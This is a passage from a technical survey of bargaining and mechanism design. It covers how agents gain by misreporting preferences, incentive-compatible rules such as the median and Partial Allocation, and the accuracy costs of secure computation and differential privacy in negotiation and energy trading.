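In the line example, suppose agent 1 reports a cost of x instead of x². Its ranking of the outcomes stays the same, but the Nash solution moves from 0.5 to about 0.423 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to about 0.382, both in agent 1's favor. DiBS still returns 0.5, and Gupta and colleagues present this as protection against agents who exaggerate.

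Suppose the agents' preferred states are 0.2 and 0.6. On a line, DiBS returns their average, 0.4. If agent 2 answers every question as though it preferred 1.0, DiBS returns 0.6, the state agent 2 actually prefers. The invariance theorem doesn't prevent this, because a monotone transformation never changes an agent's favourite outcome, and this lie does change the reported one. The mediator cannot detect the lie from the answers, since an agent who really preferred 1.0 would give the same ones.

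Agent 2 has to know agent 1's favourite to hit 0.6 exactly, but here any claim above 0.6, up to 1.0, brings the outcome closer to 0.6 than an honest claim does. Agent 1 can exaggerate too. If x must lie between 0 and 1, agent 1 claims 0, agent 2 claims 1, and DiBS returns 0.5. Neither agent can then gain by changing its claim alone. If x has no limits, no pair of claims is stable, because at least one agent always wants to make a more extreme claim.

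### The median rule

When the possible outcomes lie on a line and the number of agents is odd, the mediator can remove the incentive to misreport by choosing the median of the agents' favourite outcomes. In *One dimensional mechanism design*, Moulin (2015) describes this rule as efficient, fair and incentive compatible if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each agent likes outcomes less as they get farther from its favourite in either direction.

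Suppose three agents have favourites 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, so the median is 0.3. The third agent wants a higher outcome, but any claim above 0.3 leaves the median unchanged and any claim below 0.3 lowers it. Similarly, the first agent wants a lower outcome but can change the median only by raising it. The second already has its favourite. Under DiBS, however, the third agent could raise the outcome from 0.367 to 0.5 by claiming 1.0.

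The median also doesn't depend on how the mediator measures the outcomes. In the earlier example of a square plot of land, three agents would get the same plot whether the mediator described it by side length or area. The drawback, as with adding unit directions, is that the rule ignores how far away the other favourites are.

Two agents have no middle favourite, but the mediator can include a fixed number, such as 0.5, alongside their favourites and take the median of all three. Moulin introduced fixed numbers of this kind in 1980. With favourites of 0.2 and 0.6, this rule returns 0.5. DiBS gives the same outcome as this rule when both agents exaggerate, for any pair of favourites between 0 and 1. The median is the better choice for a mediator who expects lies, because each agent can simply tell the truth without predicting what the other will claim.

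### Hiding risk aversion

Under the classical solutions, an agent can gain by misreporting its attitude to risk, even if it reports its ranking of outcomes truthfully. In the cake example, B can claim to be risk-neutral and raise its Nash share from 1/3 to 1/2, and its Kalai-Smorodinsky share from 0.382 to 1/2. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) works through an equivalent case in which the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over a tariff. The table gives B's Nash share of the cake when each agent can report either a linear or a square-root utility.

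| | B reports square root | B reports linear |
|---|---|---|
| A reports linear | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| A reports square root | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Each agent does better by reporting a linear utility function, whatever the other reports. Crawford and Varian (1979) showed this in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* for any two agents who divide a single good and can report any concave utility function. Both agents therefore report linear utilities, and each gets half of the good.

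*Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) uses a property of the Nash solution that helps explain this result. If disagreement is worth 0 to both agents, each gets at least half of its largest reported utility. This follows from a step in the solution's uniqueness proof: when utilities are scaled to put the solution at (1, 1), no outcome gives the agents more than 2 in total, so neither can get more than twice its utility at the solution. An agent can therefore secure at least half the cake by reporting a linear utility, and if both agents do so, neither can get more than half.

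The mediator could have reached this division without asking any questions. It also favours the more risk-averse agent, which has more to hide.

The result depends on restricting reports to concave functions. Gómez removes this restriction and assumes that a coin toss decides who gets the whole cake if the reported feasible set is not convex. B is indifferent between that toss and a quarter of the cake, and A is indifferent between it and half. Every division that gives B between a quarter and a half is then an equilibrium outcome for some pair of reports. The true Nash division is one of them, but the agents have no reason to settle on it in particular.

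The agent who commits to a report first has an advantage. For example, A could claim that three quarters of the cake is worth only half as much to it as the whole cake. Any agreement would then have to give A at least three quarters, and B's best option would be to accept the rest.

### Lying about goods

When there are several goods, agents can also lie about which ones they want. In the two-goods example, where A's utility is 3x₁ + x₂ and B's is x₁ + x₂, honest reports give good 1 to A and good 2 to B. If B instead reports 2.9x₁ + x₂, the Nash solution gives A only 67% of good 1 and B everything else. B's true utility rises from 1 to 1.33, while A's falls from 3 to 2.02.

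A can protect itself by lying too. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) studies two agents who report concave, increasing utility functions and tie-breaking rules. For a class of solutions that includes Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky, every market equilibrium with equal budgets under the true utilities is also an equilibrium outcome of the reporting game. The market is modified slightly so that no agent can ask for more of a good than exists.

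In the example, both agents can report x₁ + x₂. Each must then get at least half of the reported total, which is one unit of goods, so the other can get at most one unit. It is as if each agent had one token to spend and both goods cost one token per unit. A's best choice is all of good 1, and B is content with good 2, so a suitable tie-breaking rule gives the same outcome as honest reports.

Misreporting therefore need not lead to a bad allocation. But Gómez notes that Sobel also found equilibria with non-linear reports, and the agents must know a lot about each other to work out which false reports to make. A mediator who wants the market outcome can get it more directly by running the market.

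### Discarding goods to make honesty optimal

Lin Zhou proved in 1991 that, when a mediator allocates several divisible goods between two agents, any efficient rule that always makes honesty optimal gives everything to the same agent, whatever the agents report. James Schummer later showed that this remains true even if all utilities are linear.

Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, give up some efficiency instead. Their Partial Allocation mechanism covers utilities that scale in proportion to the bundle. With equally weighted agents, it works as follows:

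1. Compute the division x* that maximises the product of the reported utilities.
2. For each agent i, compute the division x₋ᵢ that would maximise the product for the other agents if i were absent.
3. Give agent i a fraction fᵢ of its bundle in x*, and discard the rest.

The fraction is

fᵢ = Πⱼ≠ᵢ uⱼ(x*) / Πⱼ≠ᵢ uⱼ(x₋ᵢ).

The more agent i's presence lowers the others' utilities, the smaller the fraction of its goods agent i keeps. In the two-goods example, B has a utility of 1 when A is present and would have 2 without A, so A keeps half of good 1. A has a utility of 3 and would have 4 without B, so B keeps three quarters of good 2. The final utilities are 1.5 for A and 0.75 for B.

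Agent i's final utility is its true utility from its full bundle multiplied by fᵢ. The numerator of this expression is the product of agent i's true utility and the others' reported utilities. Agent i's report cannot affect the denominator, so agent i wants the mediator to maximise the numerator. The mediator does so if agent i tells the truth, so honesty is optimal. For example, if B reports 2.9x₁ + x₂ again, its full bundle is worth 1.33, but it keeps only about half, so its final utility is 0.67 instead of the 0.75 it would get by telling the truth.

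The guarantee follows from proportional fairness, because the agents' percentage changes from x* cannot add up to more than zero. If agent i leaves, its own change is −100%, so the others' gains add up to at most 100%. The product of their utilities grows most when these gains are equal, so with n agents

fᵢ ≥ (1 + 1/(n − 1))^(−(n−1)).

The mechanism guarantees each agent at least 1/2 of its utility in the proportionally fair division when there are two agents, and 4/9 when there are three. As the group grows, the guaranteed fraction falls towards 1/e, or about 0.368, but never below it. Cole and colleagues also prove that no mechanism that always makes honesty optimal can guarantee more than (n + 1)/(2n) for n agents, which is 3/4 for two agents and approaches 1/2 for large groups.

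The waste can be severe. If two agents share one cake, each keeps a quarter and the mediator throws away half. In the two-goods example, both agents would prefer the equilibrium of the trading post, where their utilities are 2.11 and 1.08 even though they bid strategically. The mediator must also actually destroy the surplus, because agents who expect to share it later may again have a reason to lie.

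A mechanism can waste much less when many agents compete for each good. Cole and colleagues describe a second mechanism, for linear utilities, in which each agent has one token. It guarantees each agent at least a fraction p/⌈p⌉ of its proportionally fair utility, where p is the market price of the good for which this ratio is smallest and ⌈p⌉ is that price rounded up. If every price is above 20, everyone gets at least 95% of their proportionally fair utility. The motivating example is the Czechoslovak privatisation of the early 1990s, in which citizens used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms.

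### A game that leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

If the agents know each other's utilities, a mediator who does not know them can design a game whose equilibrium is the outcome it wants. Moulin did this for two agents in *Implementing the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (1984). Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014), in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, describe the game in these steps:

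1. Each agent bids a probability q between 0 and 1.
2. The agent with the lower bid becomes the leader and proposes an outcome.
3. The other agent accepts the proposal or rejects it. If it rejects, it gets its favourite outcome with probability 1 − q, where q is the leader's bid, and disagreement otherwise.

Each agent's utility is scaled to 0 at disagreement and 1 at its favourite outcome. If the leader bid q, rejecting is worth 1 − q to the follower, so the leader has to offer at least that much. A low bid wins the right to propose but raises the utility the leader must offer the follower. The table shows this trade-off for the cake example.

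| Leader's bid | Follower's utility | A's utility as leader | B's utility as leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.707 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.632 |
| 0.382 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.548 |

At a bid of 0.4, leading is still better than following, so each agent wants to bid slightly less than the other. At 0.382 the two are equally good, and below that following is better. Both agents therefore bid about 0.382, and each gets 61.8% of its largest possible gain, which is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

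The agents need far more information than the mediator, who only has to enforce the rules and carry out the lottery. Suppose A leads with a bid of 0.382 and offers B 38.2% of the cake, believing that B is risk-averse and values this at 0.618. If B is actually risk-neutral, the offer is worth only 0.382 to B, so B rejects it. B then gets the whole cake with probability 0.618, and A gets nothing either way.

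The game also requires that each agent's favourite outcome be no better for the other agent than disagreement. Dividing a cake meets this condition, but many shared decisions do not. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Bargaining Solutions* (Miyagawa, 2002) makes the same assumption and describes a family of four-stage games for two agents. The mediator can obtain the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky or relative utilitarian solution by changing only the rule for counter-proposals in the second stage.

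With more than two agents, equalising the fractions can waste gains. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) gives an example in which three agents could get fractions of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, but the direct extension of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives everyone 0.6. The lexicographic maxmin solution raises the lowest fraction as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on, so it selects 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. A simple extension of Moulin's auction can fail to reach this outcome, because an agent can promise itself an unrealistic utility that no other agent has a reason to challenge. The paper's mechanism instead has the agents choose between pairs of proposals, as in a knockout tournament. It works for any number of agents, but they must still know each other's utilities, and groups may be able to manipulate the result.

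### Trade when values are private

If each agent knows only its own utility, even a simple sale can fail. Suppose a seller owns an item and a buyer may want it, and each knows only its own value in money. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, if the values are independent and come from continuous ranges that overlap, no mechanism can satisfy all of these conditions:

- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller, and only then.
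- Each agent does best by being honest if the other is honest.
- Neither agent expects to lose by taking part.
- The mediator does not have to add money.

The mediator can remove the buyer's reason to understate its value by charging it the seller's reported value, so that the buyer's own report never affects the price it pays. Similarly, the mediator can remove the seller's reason to overstate its value by paying it the buyer's reported value. For example, if the buyer's value is 0.8 and the seller's is 0.5, the buyer pays 0.5 and the seller receives 0.8. The mediator has to add the difference of 0.3, which equals the entire gain from the trade. If both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, this subsidy averages 1/6, and no other payment rule that meets the first three conditions works with a smaller one. Without a subsidy, the best mechanism allows a sale only if the buyer's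 value is at least 0.25 higher than the seller's, which preserves about 84% of the possible gains.

The outlook is better when the agents share ownership at the start. Many partnership agreements let one partner name a price, at which the other must either buy or sell. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* explains that this can give the firm to the partner who values it less, because the partner naming the price may not name their true value. Suppose two equal partners each have a value between 0 and 1 for the whole firm, with every value equally likely. A partner whose value is 0.8 does best to name a price of 0.65. If the other partner's value is 0.7, they buy the firm even though the first partner values it more. The paper describes a bidding game that avoids this mistake and leaves both partners willing to take part, by making each partner's payment depend on all the bids.

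### Choosing among honest auctions

A mediator can also limit its choice to mechanisms that make honesty optimal, then use a bargaining solution to choose among them. Babaioff, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms* for a seller with one item and several buyers. The mediator knows the probability distribution of the buyers' values but not the values themselves. Each mechanism gives the seller an expected revenue and the buyers an expected total surplus, and these pairs form the feasible set.

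With one buyer whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the efficient mechanisms are fixed prices. At price p, the seller gains p(1 − p) on average and the buyer gains (1 − p)²/2 on average. The most the seller can gain is 1/4, and the most the buyer can gain is 1/2. The Kalai-Smorodinsky price is 0.2, which gives each side 64% of its maximum and preserves 96% of the largest possible total gain. The Nash price is 0.25, which preserves 94% of that total.

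With several buyers, the efficient mechanisms depend on the distribution. For one class of distributions with tails at least as heavy as an exponential's, every efficient mechanism is a second-price auction with a minimum price, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the larger of the second-highest bid and the minimum. A lower minimum favours the buyers. As the number of buyers grows, both bargaining solutions preserve almost all of the possible gains.

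For other distributions, the two solutions can give very different results. Babaioff and colleagues prove that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution always achieves at least half of the largest possible total gain. The mediator could toss a coin between the mechanism that is best for the seller and the one that is best for the buyers, which would give each side at least half of its maximum. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution must also give each side at least half of its maximum. Since the total gain under any mechanism is at most the sum of the two maximums, the solution achieves at least half of the largest total.

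The Nash solution has no such guarantee. In a large market with an unfavourable light-tailed distribution, it can preserve an arbitrarily small fraction of the possible gains. It maximises the product of the seller's revenue and each buyer's utility, so a large group of buyers dominates the product. With 100 buyers, a 1% increase in each buyer's utility multiplies the product by 2.7, enough to outweigh a 60% fall in revenue. For light-tailed distributions, the mechanisms that most favour buyers restrict the bids buyers can make. These restrictions weaken competition, but they also produce ties that a buyer with a low value may win.

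Babaioff and colleagues also test a version that multiplies the seller's revenue by the buyers' total surplus. It preserves at least half of the possible gains in large markets with light-tailed distributions, so the failure comes from counting each buyer as a separate party.

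## Privacy and its cost in accuracy

Honest agents may still want to keep their preferences private. An employer who learns that a union would give up a pay rise for two more days of holiday can use that knowledge in the next negotiation. An agent might want to hide its utility numbers, or to hide its preferences from the mediator or from anyone who sees the outcome. A method that achieves one of these aims may not help with the others.

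Gupta and colleagues suggest that people may withhold their utilities for privacy, and name privacy-sensitive applications as a use for direction-based bargaining. However, withholding utilities hides only their numerical values.

### What directions reveal

An agent's preferred direction is perpendicular to its indifference curve, the set of outcomes it likes as much as the current one. A mediator can trace this curve by taking a small step at right angles to the direction, asking for the new direction, and repeating. For an agent with cost x² + 4y², the curve through any point has slope −x/(4y), so the curves must be the ellipses on which x² + 4y² is constant. With enough starting points, the mediator recovers all the agent's indifference curves and knows which ones it prefers. Only the strength of the agent's preferences and its attitude to risk remain hidden.

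A mediator that knows the form of the cost needs far fewer answers. If it knows that the cost is x² + cy² for some c, it can work out that c is about 4 from the single direction (−0.24, −0.97) at x = y = 1.

DiBS also requires each agent's preferred state, which may be what the agent most wants to hide. If the states lie on a line, ten left-or-right answers locate the preferred state to within a thousandth of the range.

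### Adding up secret numbers

Secure computation lets agents calculate a result from private numbers without showing those numbers to anyone. The simplest example is a secret sum. Suppose three agents have preferred states of 20, 30 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. On a line, DiBS returns their average. The agents can compute it as follows, keeping only the last three digits of every sum:

1. Each agent splits its number into three random parts that add up to it.
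2. It keeps one part and sends one to each of the other agents.
3. Each agent adds up the parts it now holds and tells the mediator the total.
4. The mediator adds the three totals and divides by three.

| | Agent 1 holds | Agent 2 holds | Agent 3 holds | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of 20 | 412 | 871 | 737 | 020 |
| Parts of 30 | 655 | 108 | 267 | 030 |
| Parts of 60 | 093 | 540 | 427 | 060 |
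| Total | 160 | 519 | 431 | 110 |

The mediator learns that the average is 36.7, but the totals it sees are random apart from their sum. Agent 2 holds 871, one part of agent 1's number, and that part is equally likely to be 871 whatever agent 1's number is.

When there are several issues, the agents can use a secret sum at every step of DiBS. Each agent computes its own pull on the proposal, and the mediator sees only the sum of these pulls. The sequence of sums may still reveal more than the final outcome does.

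Secure computation cannot hide what the outcome reveals. If two agents have preferred states of 20 and 60, DiBS returns 40, and agent 1 can calculate that agent 2's preferred state is 2 × 40 − 20 = 60. Encryption cannot prevent this, because agent 1 uses only the outcome and its own preferred state. In the example with three agents, agent 1 learns only that the other two preferred states add up to 90. But agents 1 and 2 can work out agent 3's preferred state if they share theirs with each other.

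A mediator can use secure computation with numerical utilities too. In *A Secure and Fair Protocol*, Fujita, Ito and Klein (2010) describe a procedure that finds the Pareto optimal contracts without revealing the agents' utilities, then selects one by a fairness criterion. They do not use the Nash solution, because interdependent issues can produce several Nash outcomes, all of them poor in total utility and fairness.

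### Nash bargaining between electricity networks

Engineers have applied Nash bargaining to energy trading, where participants want to keep their operating data private. *Incentivizing Energy Trading for Interconnected Microgrids* (Wang and Huang, 2016) studies microgrids, local networks with their own generators, batteries and users. Each microgrid's disagreement cost is the lowest cost it can achieve without trading.

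Because the microgrids can pay one another, the Nash problem splits into two steps. They first find the trades that minimise their total cost, then choose payments that maximise the product of their savings. For a fixed total, the product is largest when the savings are equal. Suppose that, before any payments, the trades save one microgrid 50, save another 40 and cost a third 30. The total saving is 60, so each should end up with 20. The first pays 30, the second pays 20, and the third receives 50.

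Wang and Huang solve both steps with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which divides a large optimisation problem among the participants. In each round of the first step, a clearing house sends each microgrid suggested trades and prices. The microgrid reports back the trades that minimise its own cost plus a penalty for departing from the suggestions. If one microgrid asks to buy 10 units and its partner offers 6, the clearing house suggests 8 (when their prices are equal) and adjusts the prices. Each microgrid keeps its data on generators, batteries and users private.

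This method converges to the same solution as a central calculation, so keeping the data local does not reduce accuracy. In simulations with wind data from Hong Kong, trading reduced the microgrids' total cost by up to 13.2%.

However, the reports reveal much about a microgrid's utility. A microgrid asks for the amount at which one more unit would save it as much as that unit costs, including any added penalty. Suppose the clearing house suggests buying 8 units at a price of 5, and the penalty is half the squared departure from the suggestion. If the microgrid asks for 10 units, the last unit must save it 7, which is the price of 5 plus an added penalty of 2. After many rounds at different prices, the clearing house can estimate how the microgrid's saving depends on the amount it trades, which is a numerical utility that a mediator who asked only for directions would never learn.

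The payments leak information too. Since all the final savings are equal, the difference between two microgrids' payments equals the difference between their savings before payment. In the example, the clearing house can tell that the trades saved the first microgrid 10 more than the second.

Dvorkin, Van Hentenryck and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Distributed Optimal Power Flow*, warn that observers can infer private data from the signals participants exchange in ADMM. They add random noise to each participant's results in every round and study how this affects convergence and cost on a 118-node test network.

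Many energy-trading schemes still rely on plain ADMM. For example, *Sustainable and Efficient Renewable-Driven Energy Trading via Neural-Enhanced Time-Adaptive Robust Nash Bargaining* (2023) uses it to keep internal data private when a gas network bargains with an electricity network. In *Privacy-protected P2P electricity and carbon emission trading markets*, Lou, Jin and colleagues (2025) compare 13 earlier schemes, several of them based on Nash bargaining, and list none that protects the exchanged values. Their method disguises those values with factors that change every round. It took 12.65% less computing time than ADMM, so disguising the values need not slow the calculation.

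Secure computation can also be fast enough for this purpose. In *Privacy-Preserving Peer-to-Peer Energy Trading via Hybrid Secure Computations* (2025), supply and demand matched after about 400 rounds, or four seconds, on a network with 15 nodes. But hiding the messages cannot stop participants from drawing conclusions from the final trades and payments.

### Randomised answers

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a result, including the final outcome. *Differentially Private Fair Division* (Manurangsi and Suksompong, 2022) gives the standard definition. A random procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one protected piece of its input never multiplies the probability of any result by more than e^ε. At ε = 0, the result does not depend on that piece. At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.72, so an observer who initially considers two possible preferences equally likely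 can never become more than 73% sure which is correct.

A trusted mediator can collect honest answers and randomise the outcome. If the agents don't trust the mediator, they can randomise their own answers. To make a yes-or-no answer ε-private, an agent tells the truth with probability

p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε)

and gives the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 1, p is 0.731. Errors of this kind multiply the number of questions the mediator needs by 1/(2p − 1)², which is about 4.7. With 50 issues, estimating a direction to within 5° then takes about 47,000 random questions instead of 10,000.

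However, this protects each answer only separately. Under the basic composition rule, the ε values of successive answers add up, so 47,000 answers at ε = 1 have a total ε of 47,000, which is no protection. If the agent wants a total of ε over m answers, each answer can have only ε/m. When ε/m is small, 2p − 1 is about ε/(2m). The useful part of the averaged answers then shrinks in proportion to 1/m, but the noise shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m, so asking more questions makes the estimate worse. The table shows this for a total ε of 1.

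| Questions | Probability that each answer is true | Probability that the estimate is within 90° of the preferred direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 73% |
| 10 | 0.525 | 55% |
| 100 | 0.5025 | 52% |

More advanced composition rules allow a small probability that the guarantee fails, and in return ε grows only with the square root of the number of answers. The useful part and the noise then shrink at the same rate, so extra questions no longer worsen the estimate, but they don't improve it either.

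An agent can avoid losing more privacy with each answer by randomising its preferences once and answering every question from the altered version. Further processing of a private result does not weaken the privacy guarantee. But the mediator can no longer average out the noise, because every answer contains the same error.

### Measured losses from randomisation

In *A Distributed Differentially Private Algorithm for Resource Allocation in Unboundedly Large Settings*, Danassis, Triastcyn and Faltings (2020) tested a method in which the agents themselves add the randomness. Agents competing for resources such as taxi passengers choose partly at random which one to try next. With ε at most 1, the matches achieved up to 86% of the highest possible total utility.

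To get this result, Danassis and colleagues weakened the privacy guarantee. Under the ordinary definition, a taxi in Brooklyn must sometimes try for a passenger in Manhattan, or its choices would reveal where it is. They argue that in a very large area, matching under that definition would be no better than matching at random. Their guarantee therefore makes an agent hard to distinguish only from similar agents, such as taxis in the same district.

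There appear to be no direct measurements of how much differential privacy changes a Nash solution. The closest test is in Rani's *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026), which studies software agents that bargain over a price. In one example, Alice's agent offers $2,600, $2,850 and then $2,950 for health insurance. The shrinking increases suggest that her limit is about $3,000, even if encryption protects the limit itself. In Rani's baseline, the offers follow a fixed curve that reaches the limit in the last round, so an opponent who knows the curve can calculate the limit from two offers.

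Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations, adding random noise to the offers, with more in the early rounds. The attacker in the table is a machine-learning model, and its estimate of a limit counts as correct if the error is at most 5% of the range of possible limits.

| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker finds the limit | 81.7% | 38.5% |
| Negotiations that reach agreement | 97.0% | 90.4% |
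| Average price as a share of the buyer's limit | 0.890 | 0.908 |

Always guessing the average limit would be correct about 10% of the time, so the noise removed much of the leak but not all of it. The attacker was trained only on negotiations without noise, and one also trained on noisy offers might do better.

Rani calls the ratio of price to limit "Nash surplus" and counts its increase as a slight improvement. For a buyer, the increase is a loss, because the average saving falls from 11.0% of the limit to 9.2%. Buyers also lose the agreements that the noise prevents.

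The formal guarantee is also doubtful. The noise shrinks to zero by the last round, when the offer equals the limit, so a negotiation that lasts that long reveals the limit completely. Rani relies on an advanced composition rule to bound the total ε, but the rule requires a finite ε in every round.

### Why privacy must cost accuracy

Better algorithms can reduce these losses, but there is a limit. Suppose that a change in one agent's preferences should move the outcome from a set A of acceptable outcomes to another set B, and that A and B do not overlap. Let s be the probability that an ε-private rule is right in the first case. After the change, the rule must still choose from A with probability at least s/e^ε, and all of those choices are now wrong. If the rule is to be right with probability at least s in both cases, then

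s ≤ 1 − s/e^ε, so s ≤ e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

This is the same formula as for a randomised answer. At ε = 1 the limit is 73%, and at ε = 0.1 it is 52.5%.

For example, suppose the mediator accepts any outcome within 0.05 of the DiBS solution. If two agents on a line have favourites of 0.2 and 0.6, the solution is 0.4. If the second favourite is 1.0 instead, the solution is 0.6. With ε = 1, any private rule must miss the solution by more than 0.05 at least 27% of the time in at least one of these cases.

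Larger groups lose less accuracy if no single agent has much influence. If k agents must change their preferences before the acceptable sets stop overlapping, the limit on accuracy rises to e^(kε)/(1 + e^(kε)), which is 99.995% for k = 10 and ε = 1. When N agents have favourites between 0 and 1, one agent can change their average by at most 1/N, so a trusted mediator can protect each favourite by adding Laplace noise with a typical size of 1/(Nε) to the average.

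| Agents | Error in the average that the noise exceeds 5% of the time, at ε = 1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 |

With two agents, the error can be larger than the whole range of outcomes. With 1,000, it hardly matters.

The median does not have this advantage in a divided group. Suppose 51 people live at the west end of a street and 50 at the east end, and a mediator must place a library. The median is at the west end, but it jumps to the east end if one person moves there. *Tradeoffs in Privacy, Welfare, and Fairness for Facility Location* (Fish, Gonczarowski and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to prove that, however large the group, an ε-private rule can land at least half a street from the median with probability at least 1/(1 + e^ε). A mediator who chooses the median to encourage honesty may therefore lose more accuracy to privacy than one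 who chooses the average.

The loss is much smaller when the agents' locations cluster suitably around the median. For one family of such problems, Fish and colleagues give a private rule under which the largest loss to any one agent is of order 1/(nε) of the street's length, where n is the number of agents. No private rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The rule's total loss is also of the best possible order.

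Individual rationality is harder to protect because each agent has a veto, however large the group is. Suppose one agent accepts either only outcomes below 0.4 or only outcomes above 0.6, while everyone else accepts anything. By the argument above, every private rule at ε = 1 violates this agent's limit at least 27% of the time in one of the two cases. The mediator could let agents reject the final proposal, but a rejection reveals something about the agent's preferences.

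In return for these losses, differential privacy weakens the incentive to lie. If an agent's utility is never negative, no false report can multiply its expected utility by more than e^ε. At ε = 0.1, lying can increase it by at most 10.5%.

Noise can also move resources from some agents to others. Suppose one agent's correct share of a budget is 2%, and the mediator adds or subtracts five percentage points with equal probability. Since a share cannot be negative, the agent gets 7% or nothing, which averages 3.5%. When the mediator rescales all the shares to add up to 100%, this gain comes from agents with larger shares. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) measures this loss as the extra budget needed to compensate everyone whose expected share falls.

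### Private division of separate items

For indivisible items, researchers measure the loss of accuracy from privacy by how many items would have to be removed from another agent's bundle to end any envy. Without privacy, one item is enough. Manurangsi and Suksompong consider protecting either an agent's value for one item or all of an agent's values. *Differentially Private Multicolor Discrepancy and Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Dupré la Tour, 2026) improves several of their results. The table gives the order of growth of the number of items removed, for n agents and m items, when ε is fixed, m is large and values add up across items.

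| What the mediator protects | Removals that are enough | Removals that any private rule may need |
|---|---|---|
| One value | √n + log³ m | log n |
| An agent's entire set of values | √((m/n) log n) | √((m/n) log n) |

A mediator can achieve the result in the second row without asking the agents anything, which is discouraging. Dupré la Tour's rule either assigns the items at random or uses a fixed division into bundles of nearly equal size, depending on the number of items. At ε = 1, any rule that protects an agent's entire set of values and works at least 99.8% of the time can improve on this by at most a constant factor.

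To see where the square root comes from, suppose ten agents divide 1,000 items equally, and each agent values each item at 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the allocation ignores these values, an agent's own 100 items are worth 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The best of the other nine bundles is worth about 57 to that agent, so ending its envy typically requires removing about seven items from that bundle. A private rule can depend only slightly on each agent's values, so it cannot avoid chance gaps like this.

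Protecting only one value at a time allows better guarantees, but they require a great many items. Manurangsi and Suksompong's earlier rule needs on the order of n log m removals. With ten agents and constant factors left out, there must be more than about 50,000 items for it to do better than a rule that ignores preferences, and more than about 200 million for Dupré la Tour's newer rule to do so. Dupré la Tour's rule is better suited to large numbers of agents, but it may take exponential time to compute. If every value comes from a known list of D possible numbers, Dupré la Tour gives a faster method whose number of removals grows only as a power of log(mD).
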